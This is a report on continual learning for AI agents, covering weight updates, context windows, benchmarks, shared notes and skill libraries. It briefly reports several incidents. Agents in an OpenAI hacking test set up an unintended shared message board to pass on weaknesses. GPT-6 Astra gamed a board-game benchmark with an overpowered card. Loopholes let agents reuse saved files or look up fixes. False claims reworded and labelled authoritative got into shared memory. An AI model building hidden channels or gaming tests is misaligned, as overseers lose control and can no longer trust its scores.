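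The published evidence for continual backpropagation concerns the loss of a network's ability to learn, rather than forgetting. In the experiment with pairs of photographs, Dohare and colleagues measured how well the network learned each new pair, but not whether it still recognised the earlier ones. Replacing little-used units could make forgetting worse, because a unit that matters only for a rare kind of invoice might be replaced during a month in which none arrives.

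The underlying idea may be more widely useful than the algorithm. If software can estimate how useful each unit or weight is, it can protect the useful ones and recycle the rest, which would address both problems. Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood, also at Alberta, proposed a method of this kind in 2024. It resembles elastic weight consolidation but also makes small random changes to unimportant weights to keep them able to learn. Its success on small networks makes the idea worth pursuing but doesn't show that it would work for large language models.

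Sutton and Javed also argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. If they are right, any agent will eventually run out of room, as Marek's small models did, and lose some of what it has learned. Forgetting would then be "curable" only in the sense that the agent could limit it to what it no longer needs. That is a reasonable aim, and human memory works somewhat like this, but a company would still have to find out what its model had forgotten. The evidence falls well short of showing that forgetting is "totally" curable.

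### The case that these methods are nearly ready

Some people who follow this research think that learning in the weights is closer to practical use than most forecasts assume. They call this an overhang, meaning that the methods, chips and data may already exist, so progress could come suddenly once a large developer combines them. Sparse updates, self-distillation and test-time training all appeared within a few months of one another, and each reduced a problem that had seemed fundamental.

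*Nested Learning*, a Google paper by Behrouz and colleagues (2025), describes a model whose layers change at different speeds, so that fast layers can take in new material while slow ones preserve the old. In one test, the model learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model working from its context lost most of the first language when it learned the second, while the new model, using layers that changed at three different speeds, kept nearly all of it.

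Large developers also have advantages that the academic teams lacked. They have the original training data, so they can replay it directly. Their models are bigger, and both Marek's and Shenfeld's results improved with model size. They already train each model in several stages without ruining what it learned in the earlier ones. The company behind the coding tool Cursor has also retrained a model on user feedback within hours.

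The argument is weaker for a model that learns from every correction as it arrives. Engineers choose the data for each of a few training stages and test the result, whereas a stream of corrections is narrow, repetitive and unchecked. O'Neill's model retained 1% under those conditions. Architectures that learn while they read also need practice at learning, and most long texts available for training are books and documents, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and doing better the next time. Developers could collect or generate such material, but it would be expensive.

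The evidence therefore supports the overhang argument for frequent, centrally prepared updates, where replay and reinforcement learning already control forgetting fairly well. A developer could plausibly move from a new version every few months to one every week without a scientific breakthrough. There is less evidence that a model can learn one fact or habit at a time over years. With Lin's sparse updates, a model was trained on a thousand facts with little forgetting, but it was a small model with memory slots, and the test covered trivia, not habits or skills. O'Neill's experiment used an ordinary model, which, even with the best method, answered fewer than half of the questions about earlier facts correctly after only twenty steps. With the fact in its prompt, the same model answered about 91% of questions acceptably, though the marking was more lenient.

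## Learning within the context window

O'Neill's model used a fact best when it was in the prompt, and putting it there takes one sentence and no gradient update. A developer might therefore avoid forgetting altogether by leaving the weights unchanged and giving each copy a context window large enough to hold everything that happens at work.

### How a model with fixed weights adapts

Fixed weights do not mean fixed behaviour, because what a network computes depends on everything in its window. Most language models link one part of the text to another through a component called attention. For each token, a layer computes three lists of numbers. The query represents the kind of information that would help at this point in the text, the key represents the kind of information the token itself carries, and the value holds that information. The layer compares the current token's query with the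 key of every earlier token and gives earlier token i the share

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

where q is the query, kᵢ is the key of token i and d is the length of the lists. It then adds up the values in these proportions. If the bookkeeper has explained the German supplier's full stops and the next invoice reads 3.400, the query at that number matches keys in the explanation, which then influences how the model reads the total.

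Models develop the ability to learn from context during pretraining, because using earlier text helps them predict later text. For example, a contract may define "the Supplier" on its first page and use the term for thirty more, so a network that uses the definition predicts the later pages better. This general skill is stored in the weights, but what the model learns from the text in its context window stays in that window.

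A correction in the context window takes effect from the next reply, without a fine-tuning run, but the model has to reread it in every new conversation, which takes computation. A 10,000-token handbook read in 1,000 conversations a day adds 10 million tokens of reading daily. Companies reduce this computation by caching the handbook's keys and values for reuse, though the model still has to compare each new token with them.

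A mistaken lesson in the context window does no lasting harm, because it disappears with the conversation. Lessons learned in context can also apply more widely than those learned through fine-tuning. A model can reason about a rule it has just read and combine it with other things it knows, which O'Neill's fine-tuned models did poorly. Skills that take practice are harder to learn in context. The agents in the simulated home gained little after their first practice task, while reinforcement learning can keep improving a model over thousands of attempts.

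### Five hundred days in a window

If a day's work comes to 30,000 tokens, a window of 15 million tokens holds 500 days, or about two working years. Most new employees learn their job in less time than that. Calculations like this support the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that in-context learning may be enough.

Current windows hold about a million tokens, which would last 33 days at 30,000 tokens a day. But 30,000 tokens is only one hour of thinking at Steinhardt's rate of 500 tokens a minute. An agent that worked at that speed for eight hours a day would fill a million-token window in about four days and a 15-million-token window in about two months, producing 240,000 tokens a day. The calculation therefore assumes that something condenses each day's work, and that the job involves mostly text, since images and video take up far more room. The model may not need to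 remember every word, just as a person who read a textbook last year may still have the skill after forgetting the wording.

Long windows also need a lot of memory. In the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, each of the 80 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, each 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.33 megabytes per token. For a single conversation, a million tokens would take up 330 gigabytes, and 15 million would take up 4.9 terabytes, more than a third of the fast memory in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 AI chips. Newer models compress their keys and values, so they need less memory.

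Accuracy may suffer too, because the shares aᵢ always add up to one. Suppose one token carries the fact the model needs, and it scores 10 points higher against the query than any other token. It gets 42% of the attention among 30,000 other tokens, 2% among a million, and 0.15% among 15 million. Real models cope better than this, because training can widen the margin and networks run many attention calculations side by side, but they can still miss a fact in a long window that they would find in a short one.

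In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when unrelated tasks share a context window. They gave four models a shuffled set of 398 problems of seven kinds, including database questions, poker hands and requests from bank customers. With a single running history of up to 100,000 tokens, the models closed only 1.5% of the gap between the score of an agent without memory and the maximum score. When a language model sorted the problems into separate histories, the figure rose to 22.2%. It reached 28.0% when the sorter could also choose among five ways of storing experience, and that version cost 65–72% less to run than the single history.

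With Claude Opus 4.7, the single history helped at first but less later. With Claude Opus 5, the agent with a single history did slightly worse than one with no memory. Distraction probably explains some of this, but the comparison also favoured separate histories, because each had its own 100,000 tokens, while the single history had to drop its oldest material. The experiment doesn't show how well a million-token window would have done.

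### Continual Learning Bench

Six of the seven kinds of problem came from the benchmark introduced in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026). Each of its six tasks is a sequence of problems that share a structure the agent has to discover. The designers chose or invented details that a model could not know from pretraining. Two or three specialists in each field then checked that the tasks were realistic and that remembering earlier problems should help.

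| Task | Problems | What an agent can learn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and price effects that three shops share | 71% |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | Table layout, units and the meaning of abbreviated names | 25% |
| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including those that are silent now | 24% |
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where the relevant code is and how to run the tests | 23% |
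| Estimating survival in an invented disease | 20 | Risk factors that five studies record differently | 7% |
| Playing poker against programmed opponents | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | 3% |

The last column gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, calculated from the paper's raw scores. Gain measures how much experience helped:

normalised gain = (stateful reward − stateless reward) / (maximum reward − stateless reward)

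A system earns the stateful reward when it keeps its experience from one problem to the next, and the stateless reward when it starts every problem afresh. Subtracting the stateless reward from the stateful reward removes the advantage of a model that was already good at the task. Dividing the difference by the gap between the stateless reward and the maximum makes tasks comparable, so a system that rises from 20% to 60% of the maximum has the same gain, 50%, as one that rises from 80% to 90%.

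In the database task, the agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews in three categories. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A correct answer scores 1 − (queries used ÷ 15), and a wrong one scores zero. The designers shortened the column names and varied the conventions, with prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for the other two categories.

The eighth question asks how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent needs only one query, and earns 0.93, if it remembers that the reviews are in a table called g2_reviews and that a 1 in the column vrf means a verified purchase. Otherwise it would need two or three queries and earn at most 0.87. Much of the gain from memory also comes from questions that agents without it failed completely.

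After question 20, the designers add a new price column for electronics to the database but keep the old one, so an agent that relies on its earlier knowledge gets an outdated price and no error message.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.05 out of 40 on this task with its history and 8.20 without it. Its normalised gain was (22.05 − 8.20) / (40 − 8.20) = 43.6%.

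### Results for the twelve systems

Asawa and colleagues compared plain in-context learning, which keeps the whole history, with several ways of condensing it. In the notepad version, the model kept its own notes. Mem0 extracted memories and retrieved the most relevant ones, while ACE maintained a playbook of lessons. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex summarised the history when it grew too long.

| System | Model | Average gain | Cost of a full run |
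|---|---|---|---|
| Plain in-context learning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Plain in-context learning | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Plain in-context learning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| Plain in-context learning | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $8 |
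| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |
| Plain in-context learning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats systems built to manage memory. On GPT-5.4, where they tried all the methods, it beat ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched its gain. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, has slightly different figures, with Mem0 ahead of plain in-context learning by 22.4% to 18.9%, and Claude Code level with it on Sonnet at 24.1%. The order at the top therefore means little. There is stronger evidence that a costly memory system can do worse than none, since ACE cost more than three times as much as plain in-context learning on the same model and gained less than half as much.

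Memory sometimes made results worse. Over 120 poker hands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) when it treated each hand separately, but only 115 with the notepad. Notes about one opponent can mislead an agent when the next opponent plays differently.

Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. They could also give too much weight to the latest result. In the sales task, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. A year later it decided it had underestimated demand, and forecast growth from 321 to 580. Both times, it failed to make good use of the longer record it had already seen.

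Another agent failed to use evidence from earlier problems. By the fifteenth problem in the survival task, it had seen studies that measured family history, education and other traits missing from the current study. It needed that evidence to estimate survival for 28 of the 36 patient groups, but it treated the definitions of those groups as belonging to a different study and gave all 28 the current study's average. A larger window would not have helped, because the earlier material was already available to the agent.

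### How far the scores can be trusted

Full marks in the database task require answering every question correctly without any exploratory queries, including the first question, when the agent has never seen the database. No learner could do that, so a gain of 25.4% does not mean that the model learned a quarter of what a person would have learned. Snorkel AI is working on human baselines for some tasks, which would be a better comparison.

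The sales task contributed nearly half of Sonnet's average gain, and the average gain over the other five tasks was about 16%. Philip and colleagues point out that the released version let agents keep files from one sales problem to the next and encouraged them to save code, models and notes. Some of the gain credited to the context window may therefore have come from saved files. They also found that the bug-fixing workspace contained later versions of the code, in which an agent could have looked up the fix. They closed both loopholes in their own experiment, so their scores for these tasks are not directly comparable with the original ones.

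The sequences are also short, with 12 to 120 problems per task, while an employee may handle thousands of cases a year. All twelve systems kept their weights fixed, so the results can't show whether training on the same experience would have worked better.

### Models released since

In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed only the twelve original systems, but other researchers have run the same tasks with newer models. In *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning*, Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured gains from the full history of 19.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.9% for GPT-5.5 and 23.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the original test, the gains were 19.5% for Opus 4.7, 20.1% for GPT-5.4 and 16.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests some progress for GPT and Gemini and none for Claude.

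Xiao and colleagues also tried to stop old mistakes from persisting. After each problem, their system revises the lessons it used. For example, an agent that has sorted numbers in descending order might note that larger numbers go first. When this produces a wrong answer to a request for ascending order, the system limits the lesson to descending lists. On Continual Learning Bench, the method's best gain was 31.7%, with GPT-5.5, which was only slightly above the gain from giving the agent its full history. Across three benchmarks, the method averaged 24.0%, compared with 16.4% for the full history. Giving the agent only the five most relevant past cases averaged 16.8%, so the full history had no overall advantage over this small selection.

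Checking lessons before reusing them may help more than storing more of them. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, removed stored lessons one at a time and measured how the agent did on later problems. In four existing systems, 12–33% of the lessons made performance worse. Their system accepts a lesson at once if feedback directly confirms it, and otherwise waits for more evidence. With GPT-5.4 it gained 23.2%, compared with 18.3% for plain in-context learning, and it also scored higher overall with the other three models they tried.

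These results leave a large gap on Continual Learning Bench, though none covers the strongest models of late 2026. Other tests of learning with fixed weights also show room for improvement. *Continual Learning Exam* uses 120 work assignments, each of which builds up through five levels. The best of 17 agent set-ups completed 47.67% of the levels, even with feedback and a chance to revise. Tencent's CL-bench has a similar name but a different purpose. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench*, it tests whether a model can reason with new knowledge supplied in its context, such as an invented legal system.

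More recently, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested models on the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, which they played up to 30 times. The models had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21.

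The models had plenty of chances to learn but explored little. Players choose a deck of cards before each game, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, yet every model used one type of deck in at least half of its practice games. Even a written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 points. (Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide, which helped more.)

Scores rose sharply in the autumn. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI reported that frontier models scored above the median human on average. In its *EBR-bench update* of 7 October 2026, however, Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the benchmark now bans.

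A higher score could also mean that a model started out better. But Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games, so the gap has nearly closed for this game. That doesn't show the same for office work, but scores from models released in the spring probably understate what the best current models can learn in context.

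### Why other copies do not benefit

The keys and values for a conversation stay with the chips that serve it, and other conversations normally have no access to them, even in the same data centre.

For one copy to benefit from another's context, software has to save the material and place it in the second copy's window. Because the copies have identical weights, the software can also transfer the first copy's keys and values directly, so the second copy doesn't have to process the material itself. The software still has to determine which copies need which material. Philip and colleagues note that different teams in a large company build agents on different models, and that an agent can't be expected to have information about the others. Their software therefore intercepts each agent's prompt and adds relevant experience before the agent starts. They tested this on one problem at a time,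 so the results don't show what happens when many copies read and write together.

Agents occasionally create their own channel for sharing information. Philip and colleagues describe an OpenAI test of hacking ability in which separately started agents set up a shared message board that nobody had intended. The agents used it to pass on weaknesses they had found, which gave later runs abilities that no single agent had reached alone.

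Even with perfect software for sharing, a context window can hold only a small fraction of what a million copies experience. If each copy produced 30,000 tokens a day, together they would produce 30 billion. A 15-million-token window could hold 500 days from one copy, or one day from 500 copies, which is 0.05% of that day's total. To fit a day's experience from all the copies, a company would have to condense it 2,000-fold.

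## Notes and skills that copies can share as text

A bookkeeper who has entered two hundred invoices might leave a colleague a three-line handover note about the suppliers that caused trouble. Copies of a model can condense their work in the same way. One copy writes down what it learned, software saves the text, and every other copy with access can read it a moment later. Steinhardt's projection covered only learning that passes through the weights. Written notes are a second route to shared learning, and developers can use them with frozen models.

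The hard parts of sharing notes are writing ones worth keeping and finding the most relevant ones. Storage space is not a problem. If a million copies each wrote one 100-token note a day, they would add 100 million tokens a day to the store, about 0.3% of the 30 billion they produce. A copy that reads the twenty most relevant notes uses 2,000 tokens of its context window.

### From one copy's task to another copy's prompt

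*SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a benchmark in which agents fix a sequence of software faults, describes a typical memory system. When an agent finishes a task, the software saves summaries of the problem, the solution and the reasoning behind it, along with the tools the agent used and whether it succeeded. An embedding model, a separate network, turns each record into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. When the next task arrives, the software converts its description into a vector too and looks for the closest matches, commonly with the formula

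similarity = (q · n) / (|q| |n|)

where q is the vector for the new task and n is the vector for a stored record. The best matches go at the start of the agent's prompt, up to a token limit.

This search happens before the agent starts work, so it can use only the task description. If the bookkeeper asks the model to "enter today's invoices", nothing in the request resembles a note about one German supplier's full stops. An agent that can search again after opening the invoice is more likely to find the note, provided it realises that there may be one.

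Compaction applies the same idea within a single job. When the window is nearly full, the harness has the model summarise the work so far, then replaces the old text with the summary. From then on, the model knows only what the summary contains about the earlier work. MIT CSAIL's *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* (2026) describes Engram, which extends this to a series of research agents working one after another. Each agent forms a hypothesis, writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results. Before it stops, it saves its code, scores and logs in an archive and writes a short digest of what it tried, what failed and why, and what the next agent should try.

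### Playbooks and skill libraries

A memory that only grows fills up with duplicates, stale advice and contradictions, according to *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026), which recommends checking each new note against the existing ones before adding, merging or rejecting it. Having the model rewrite the whole memory after every task is simpler, but one bad rewrite can destroy most of it. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) saw a memory shrink from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step. The agent's accuracy on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no memory.

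Their own system, ACE, avoids full rewrites by keeping a playbook of separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. A model fills three roles. As generator, it attempts a task and marks the entries that helped or misled it. As reflector, it examines the attempt and draws lessons from it. As curator, it turns the lessons into a few new or changed entries. Ordinary software then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, leaving unrelated entries unchanged.

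With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 57.2% without access to the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had worked. Labelling items in company accounts gives no such signal. On that task, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when ACE could learn from the correct answers and fell to 67.3% when it couldn't.

A skill library stores procedures. *SkillsVote* (2026) defines a skill as a combination of written instructions, scripts, the software they depend on, and limits on when to use it. The harness typically lists the available skills in the prompt, and the agent loads a skill's full text only when it looks relevant. An invoice skill might include a script that checks each total against the sum of its lines, which is more reliable than a written reminder to check.

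The leading developers' agents now have these features. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both support skills, according to *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* treats files such as CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md, where coding agents keep project notes and procedures, as early forms of continual learning. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, the developer sets the general procedure for memory and skills in Codex and in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and the agent can choose what to keep. Like ChatGPT's saved memories, such notes usually stay with one user, project or team.

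*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a project at Alibaba, lets users share what their agents learn. During the day, each user's agent works separately while the software records its prompts, actions, errors and replies. At night, another agent groups the sessions by the skill they used and compares the successes with the failures. It then revises the skill, writes a new one or makes no change. The system runs the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day and keeps the new one only if it does better. The next morning, every user's agent has the updated skill library.

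Ma and colleagues report that this significantly improved performance in a six-day simulation with eight users and the model Qwen3-Max. They also argue that the library can't get worse, since the system accepts only improvements. Their argument holds only for the tasks in the nightly check, and Qwen3-Max itself judges which version did better.

### Text compared with gradient updates

A person can read a note, correct it or delete it. If the German supplier changes its invoice format, somebody at the firm can update the file in a minute, but nobody can find and edit the equivalent line in a network's weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies could also delete notes to remove information for privacy or legal reasons. A note takes effect as soon as another copy reads it, and it can remain useful after the model that wrote it is replaced, whereas an adapter works only with the weights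 it was trained with.

Caching also makes long notes cheaper to use. When the ACE team ran its playbook on GPT-5.1, 91.8% of input tokens came from the cache, which cut the cost of input by 82.6%.

A note's main weakness is that it has no effect until it reaches the context window, while a gradient update can influence every answer. Notes also work poorly for anything that's hard to put into words. An experienced bookkeeper may sense that an invoice is wrong before working out why, and the robots that learned to plug in a charger relied on patterns in camera images and joint positions. Reinforcement learning can train such abilities over thousands of attempts, but a page of advice would capture little of them. Hinton saw this limitation in human communication, and it also applies to copies that share notes, although they read much faster than people do.

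The conflict between stability and plasticity also persists when knowledge is moved out of the weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that it reappears in the rule for saving notes. A permissive rule picks up new facts quickly but fills the store with duplicate and conflicting notes, while a strict one keeps the store tidy but may leave an outdated price list in use. As the store grows, searches also return more irrelevant material.

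### Whether saved experience helps with later tasks

Guan and colleagues tested this in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. In each field they arranged 100 tasks roughly from easy to hard, so an agent could reuse skills from earlier tasks in later ones. In the sequential condition, the agent received feedback after each task and could write or revise skills for the next. In the independent condition, it lost its history and skills before every task.

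Sequential work gave better results in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field. The largest gain was in healthcare, where GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 38.0% to 62.0% of the available marks. The exception was in mathematics, where Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 66.0% to 65.2%. Experience could also lower a model's score on one kind of task while raising its overall score. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on office tasks that required an exact answer fell from 100% to 50%.

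The written skills themselves contributed little. In another test, with two models and three fields, agents averaged 47% when they started each task afresh, 58% when they kept their history and feedback but wrote no skills, and also 58% when they maintained a skill library. Skills helped most when the task needed a fixed procedure or a rigid output format, while the full history was often better for open-ended work. GPT-4o, the weakest model, wrote more skills than the stronger models but reused them less often.

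Some of the improvement may also come from learning what kind of answer earns marks. For healthcare questions with one exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex improved from 32% to 86%, but for answers marked against a list of criteria, it improved only from 40% to 52%.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave agents longer assignments. An agent had 30 minutes to find the best way of making predictions from a dataset, for example by writing and testing forecasting models. It then moved on to a related dataset, in a sequence of three to five tasks. One version of the agent kept its session and files throughout, and the other started afresh each time. To measure how quickly each found good solutions, Qin and colleagues averaged the best score so far over the whole time available:

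U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ r(t) dt

where B is the time limit and r(t) is the best score that any solution had reached by time t. An early solution therefore counts for more than an equally good late one.

| Agent | Gain in speed measure (points) | Gain in final result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
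| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Saved experience helped every agent make progress sooner, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with a clearly better result. On average, agents with saved experience led by 24 points after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from producing a first working solution sooner, and Kimi K3 had one about nine minutes earlier. That would help a company with a tight deadline, but one that wanted the best possible forecast would gain little. Most comparisons use only one pair of runs each, so differences of a point or less aren't meaningful.

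Those agents kept everything, including their code and conversation history. A smaller experiment, on one sequence of energy forecasting tasks, came closer to sharing between copies. Each task began in a new session, and only written cards carried over from one task to the next. Each card recorded a claim, the evidence for it, when it applied and when it might fail. Compared with cards from an unrelated sequence, relevant cards improved the first solution of three of the four agents by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but the same three did worse on the speed measure. Sonnet 4.6 had a worse first solution but did better on speed. Final results changed little for three agents and got worse for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a very specific card led Sonnet to persist with a weaker type of forecasting model.

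*Continual Learning Exam* is harder to interpret because it included no run in which the agents lost their memories, so it doesn't show whether saved experience helped. Its agents worked through all 120 series of assignments in a fixed order with frozen weights, and each harness could keep memories and skills from one series to the next. Allowing a second attempt after feedback raised the median agent's completion rate by 5.3 percentage points, which measures the value of feedback and another try. The choice of harness made a larger difference, as the same six models, given a second attempt, completed an average of 28% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 17% in OpenClaw. Memory may explain some of that gap, but the harnesses also differ in other ways.

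How much memory helps also depends on how much there is to reuse. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task sequence in coding, research and language work. The controlled sequences were designed so that earlier tasks supplied partial solutions, evidence or methods for later ones, while the ordinary sequences didn't guarantee this. Differences in how well memory systems learned were clearer in the controlled sequences. In the ordinary ones, and on separate tasks held back for testing, gains were often small and memory sometimes made performance worse. A bookkeeper who deals with the same suppliers every month is closer to the controlled case.

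A skill can also help with one kind of task and interfere with another. In a 12-round test of code repair, *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) kept the saved skills fixed and changed only which tasks could retrieve them. This change determined whether a skill that helped with its own family of faults raised or lowered overall performance.

*SCLATE* (2026) reports more favourable results. Across ten models, every memory system did better than the same harness without memory. But adding a separate memory system to the harness's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

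### How repeated rewriting spoils notes

The gains may not last if agents keep revising what they wrote. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from ACE's, gave a coding agent full control of its memory, including the ability to inspect, revise and delete anything in it, while it worked on a long series of visual puzzles.

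| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring from the peak of a fluctuating score makes any later fall look larger. Even so, two of the four models ended with scores well below what they would have had without memory, and only Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain.

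Updating notes lowered scores even when the experience behind them was good. In another test, GPT-5.4 wrote its notes from correct solutions to the same puzzles it would face again. It solved 58.5% of them per attempt without memory, but only 38.5% after ten rounds of updating its notes. On a smaller set of puzzles, writing notes from all the solutions in one pass did not lower the score, while updating them after each puzzle roughly halved it. Each revision starts from the last version of the notes, so small errors accumulate.

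Zhang and colleagues found that the models grouped puzzles that only looked alike, dropped the conditions under which a lesson held, and generalised too readily from a narrow run of examples. "Full stops separate thousands" also drops a condition, because it leaves out the supplier it applies to.

Keeping the raw records of past attempts often worked about as well as distilling lessons from them. But the records grow without limit, and a copy that needs one fact shouldn't have to read everything another copy recorded. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the records as evidence and condensing them only when there is a reason to. The agent can then repair a bad summary from the records, which it can't do after a bad gradient update.

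### Several copies writing to one memory

A mistaken note in a shared file can mislead every copy that reads it, not just one user's copy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Over six rounds, six agents running on the same model received information from different invented sources, read a common memory and proposed claims to add to it. A separate agent then answered questions using only that memory. The experiment covered 100 set-ups for each of four models: Claude Opus 5 and three much smaller ones.

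When the memory held a false claim and nothing to contradict it, the answering agent repeated the claim 97–99% of the time, even with the strongest model.

The team then tried several rules for deciding which claims to accept. The ranges cover the four models.

| Rule | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% |
| Let the same model judge each claim | 33–100% | 32–100% |
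| Require two independent sources | 12–31% | 5–13% |
| Require a new, authoritative source and no contradiction | 12–16% | 13–48% |

Requiring two sources kept out many errors but rejected an even larger share of true claims, because a true claim often had only one source. Counting agreement is also unreliable when agents read one another's notes. An agent that rephrases a claim from the shared memory seems to confirm it but adds no evidence. Removing duplicates shortened the memory but hardly improved its accuracy.

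The rule about authoritative sources worked best: the answering agent gave the false answer in 6–9% of cases, compared with 32–47% when the memory accepted everything. But the rule relied on each source's label, and no practical rule reliably stopped false claims that somebody had reworded and labelled authoritative. The answering agent could consult only the memory, so the experiment probably overstates the danger for a bookkeeping agent that can check the invoice. It is more realistic for questions that a copy can't easily check, such as what a customer agreed to on the phone.

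Errors can spread even when only one agent writes to the store. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) tested an agent that repeatedly retrieved a few of its own records, answered a question and saved the answer as a new record. The store could become 99% false without an attacker. Accepting only answers that most records supported made this worse once most records were false, because the rule then blocked corrections.

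A simple model shows why the majority matters. Suppose an agent draws five records at random and adopts the answer most of them support. If 40% of all records are false, most of its sample is false 32% of the time, so its new records are more accurate than the old ones and the store improves. If 60% are false, most of its sample is false 68% of the time, and the store gets worse with every answer.

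Copies that write at the same time can also undo one another's work. Two copies might open the supplier list together. One saves a new bank account number, and then the other saves its own version with the old number still in it. Databases have had precise rules for such conflicts for decades. In March, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) found no equivalent for agents' memories, but by June *Always-On Agents* (2026) cited a first formal treatment.

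*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement in which only one agent, the memory manager, may change the store. This prevents accidental overwriting, but the manager still has to decide which of two conflicting claims is true, and a single manager would be a bottleneck for a million copies.

These multi-agent experiments used six and eight agents at a time. Qin and colleagues leave learning across many agents to future work and expect the outcome to depend on which agents can read which others' notes. No one has tested how a false note would spread among thousands of copies, or how quickly a correction would reach the same copies.

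### The case for notes as the default path

Some people who use these agents think notes will be enough for most practical purposes, even without a better way to update weights. They think an agent needs only a short set of reminders that always stays in its context window and detailed documentation that it can look up. For example, an agent might be reminded that the firm writes to customers in German and where to find the supplier list, and look up everything else.

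A context window looks large enough to hold an agent's notes. Suppose an agent has a window of a million tokens and reserves half for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of reminders for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If most reminders only point to a document, 1,000 tokens a day may be enough, and the space lasts 500 days. By then the developer will have released a better model, which can read the old notes, shorten them and continue adding to them. A firm that had trained the same knowledge into its own version of the weights would have to repeat the training on the new model.

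Developers could also train models to write better notes. After a task, the model would write notes, and new copies would use them on other tasks, some similar and some unrelated. Reinforcement learning would reward notes that raised the new copies' scores, with a penalty for length. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note. This proposal is untested, but it needs no new kind of training, and developers already have a reason to improve compaction.

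The ARC-AGI-3 results give this view some support, since the best score with written notes alone rose considerably between September and December 2026. But GPT-6.2 Astra still did much better when the software also preserved the model's earlier reasoning, so its notes left out much of what it needed.

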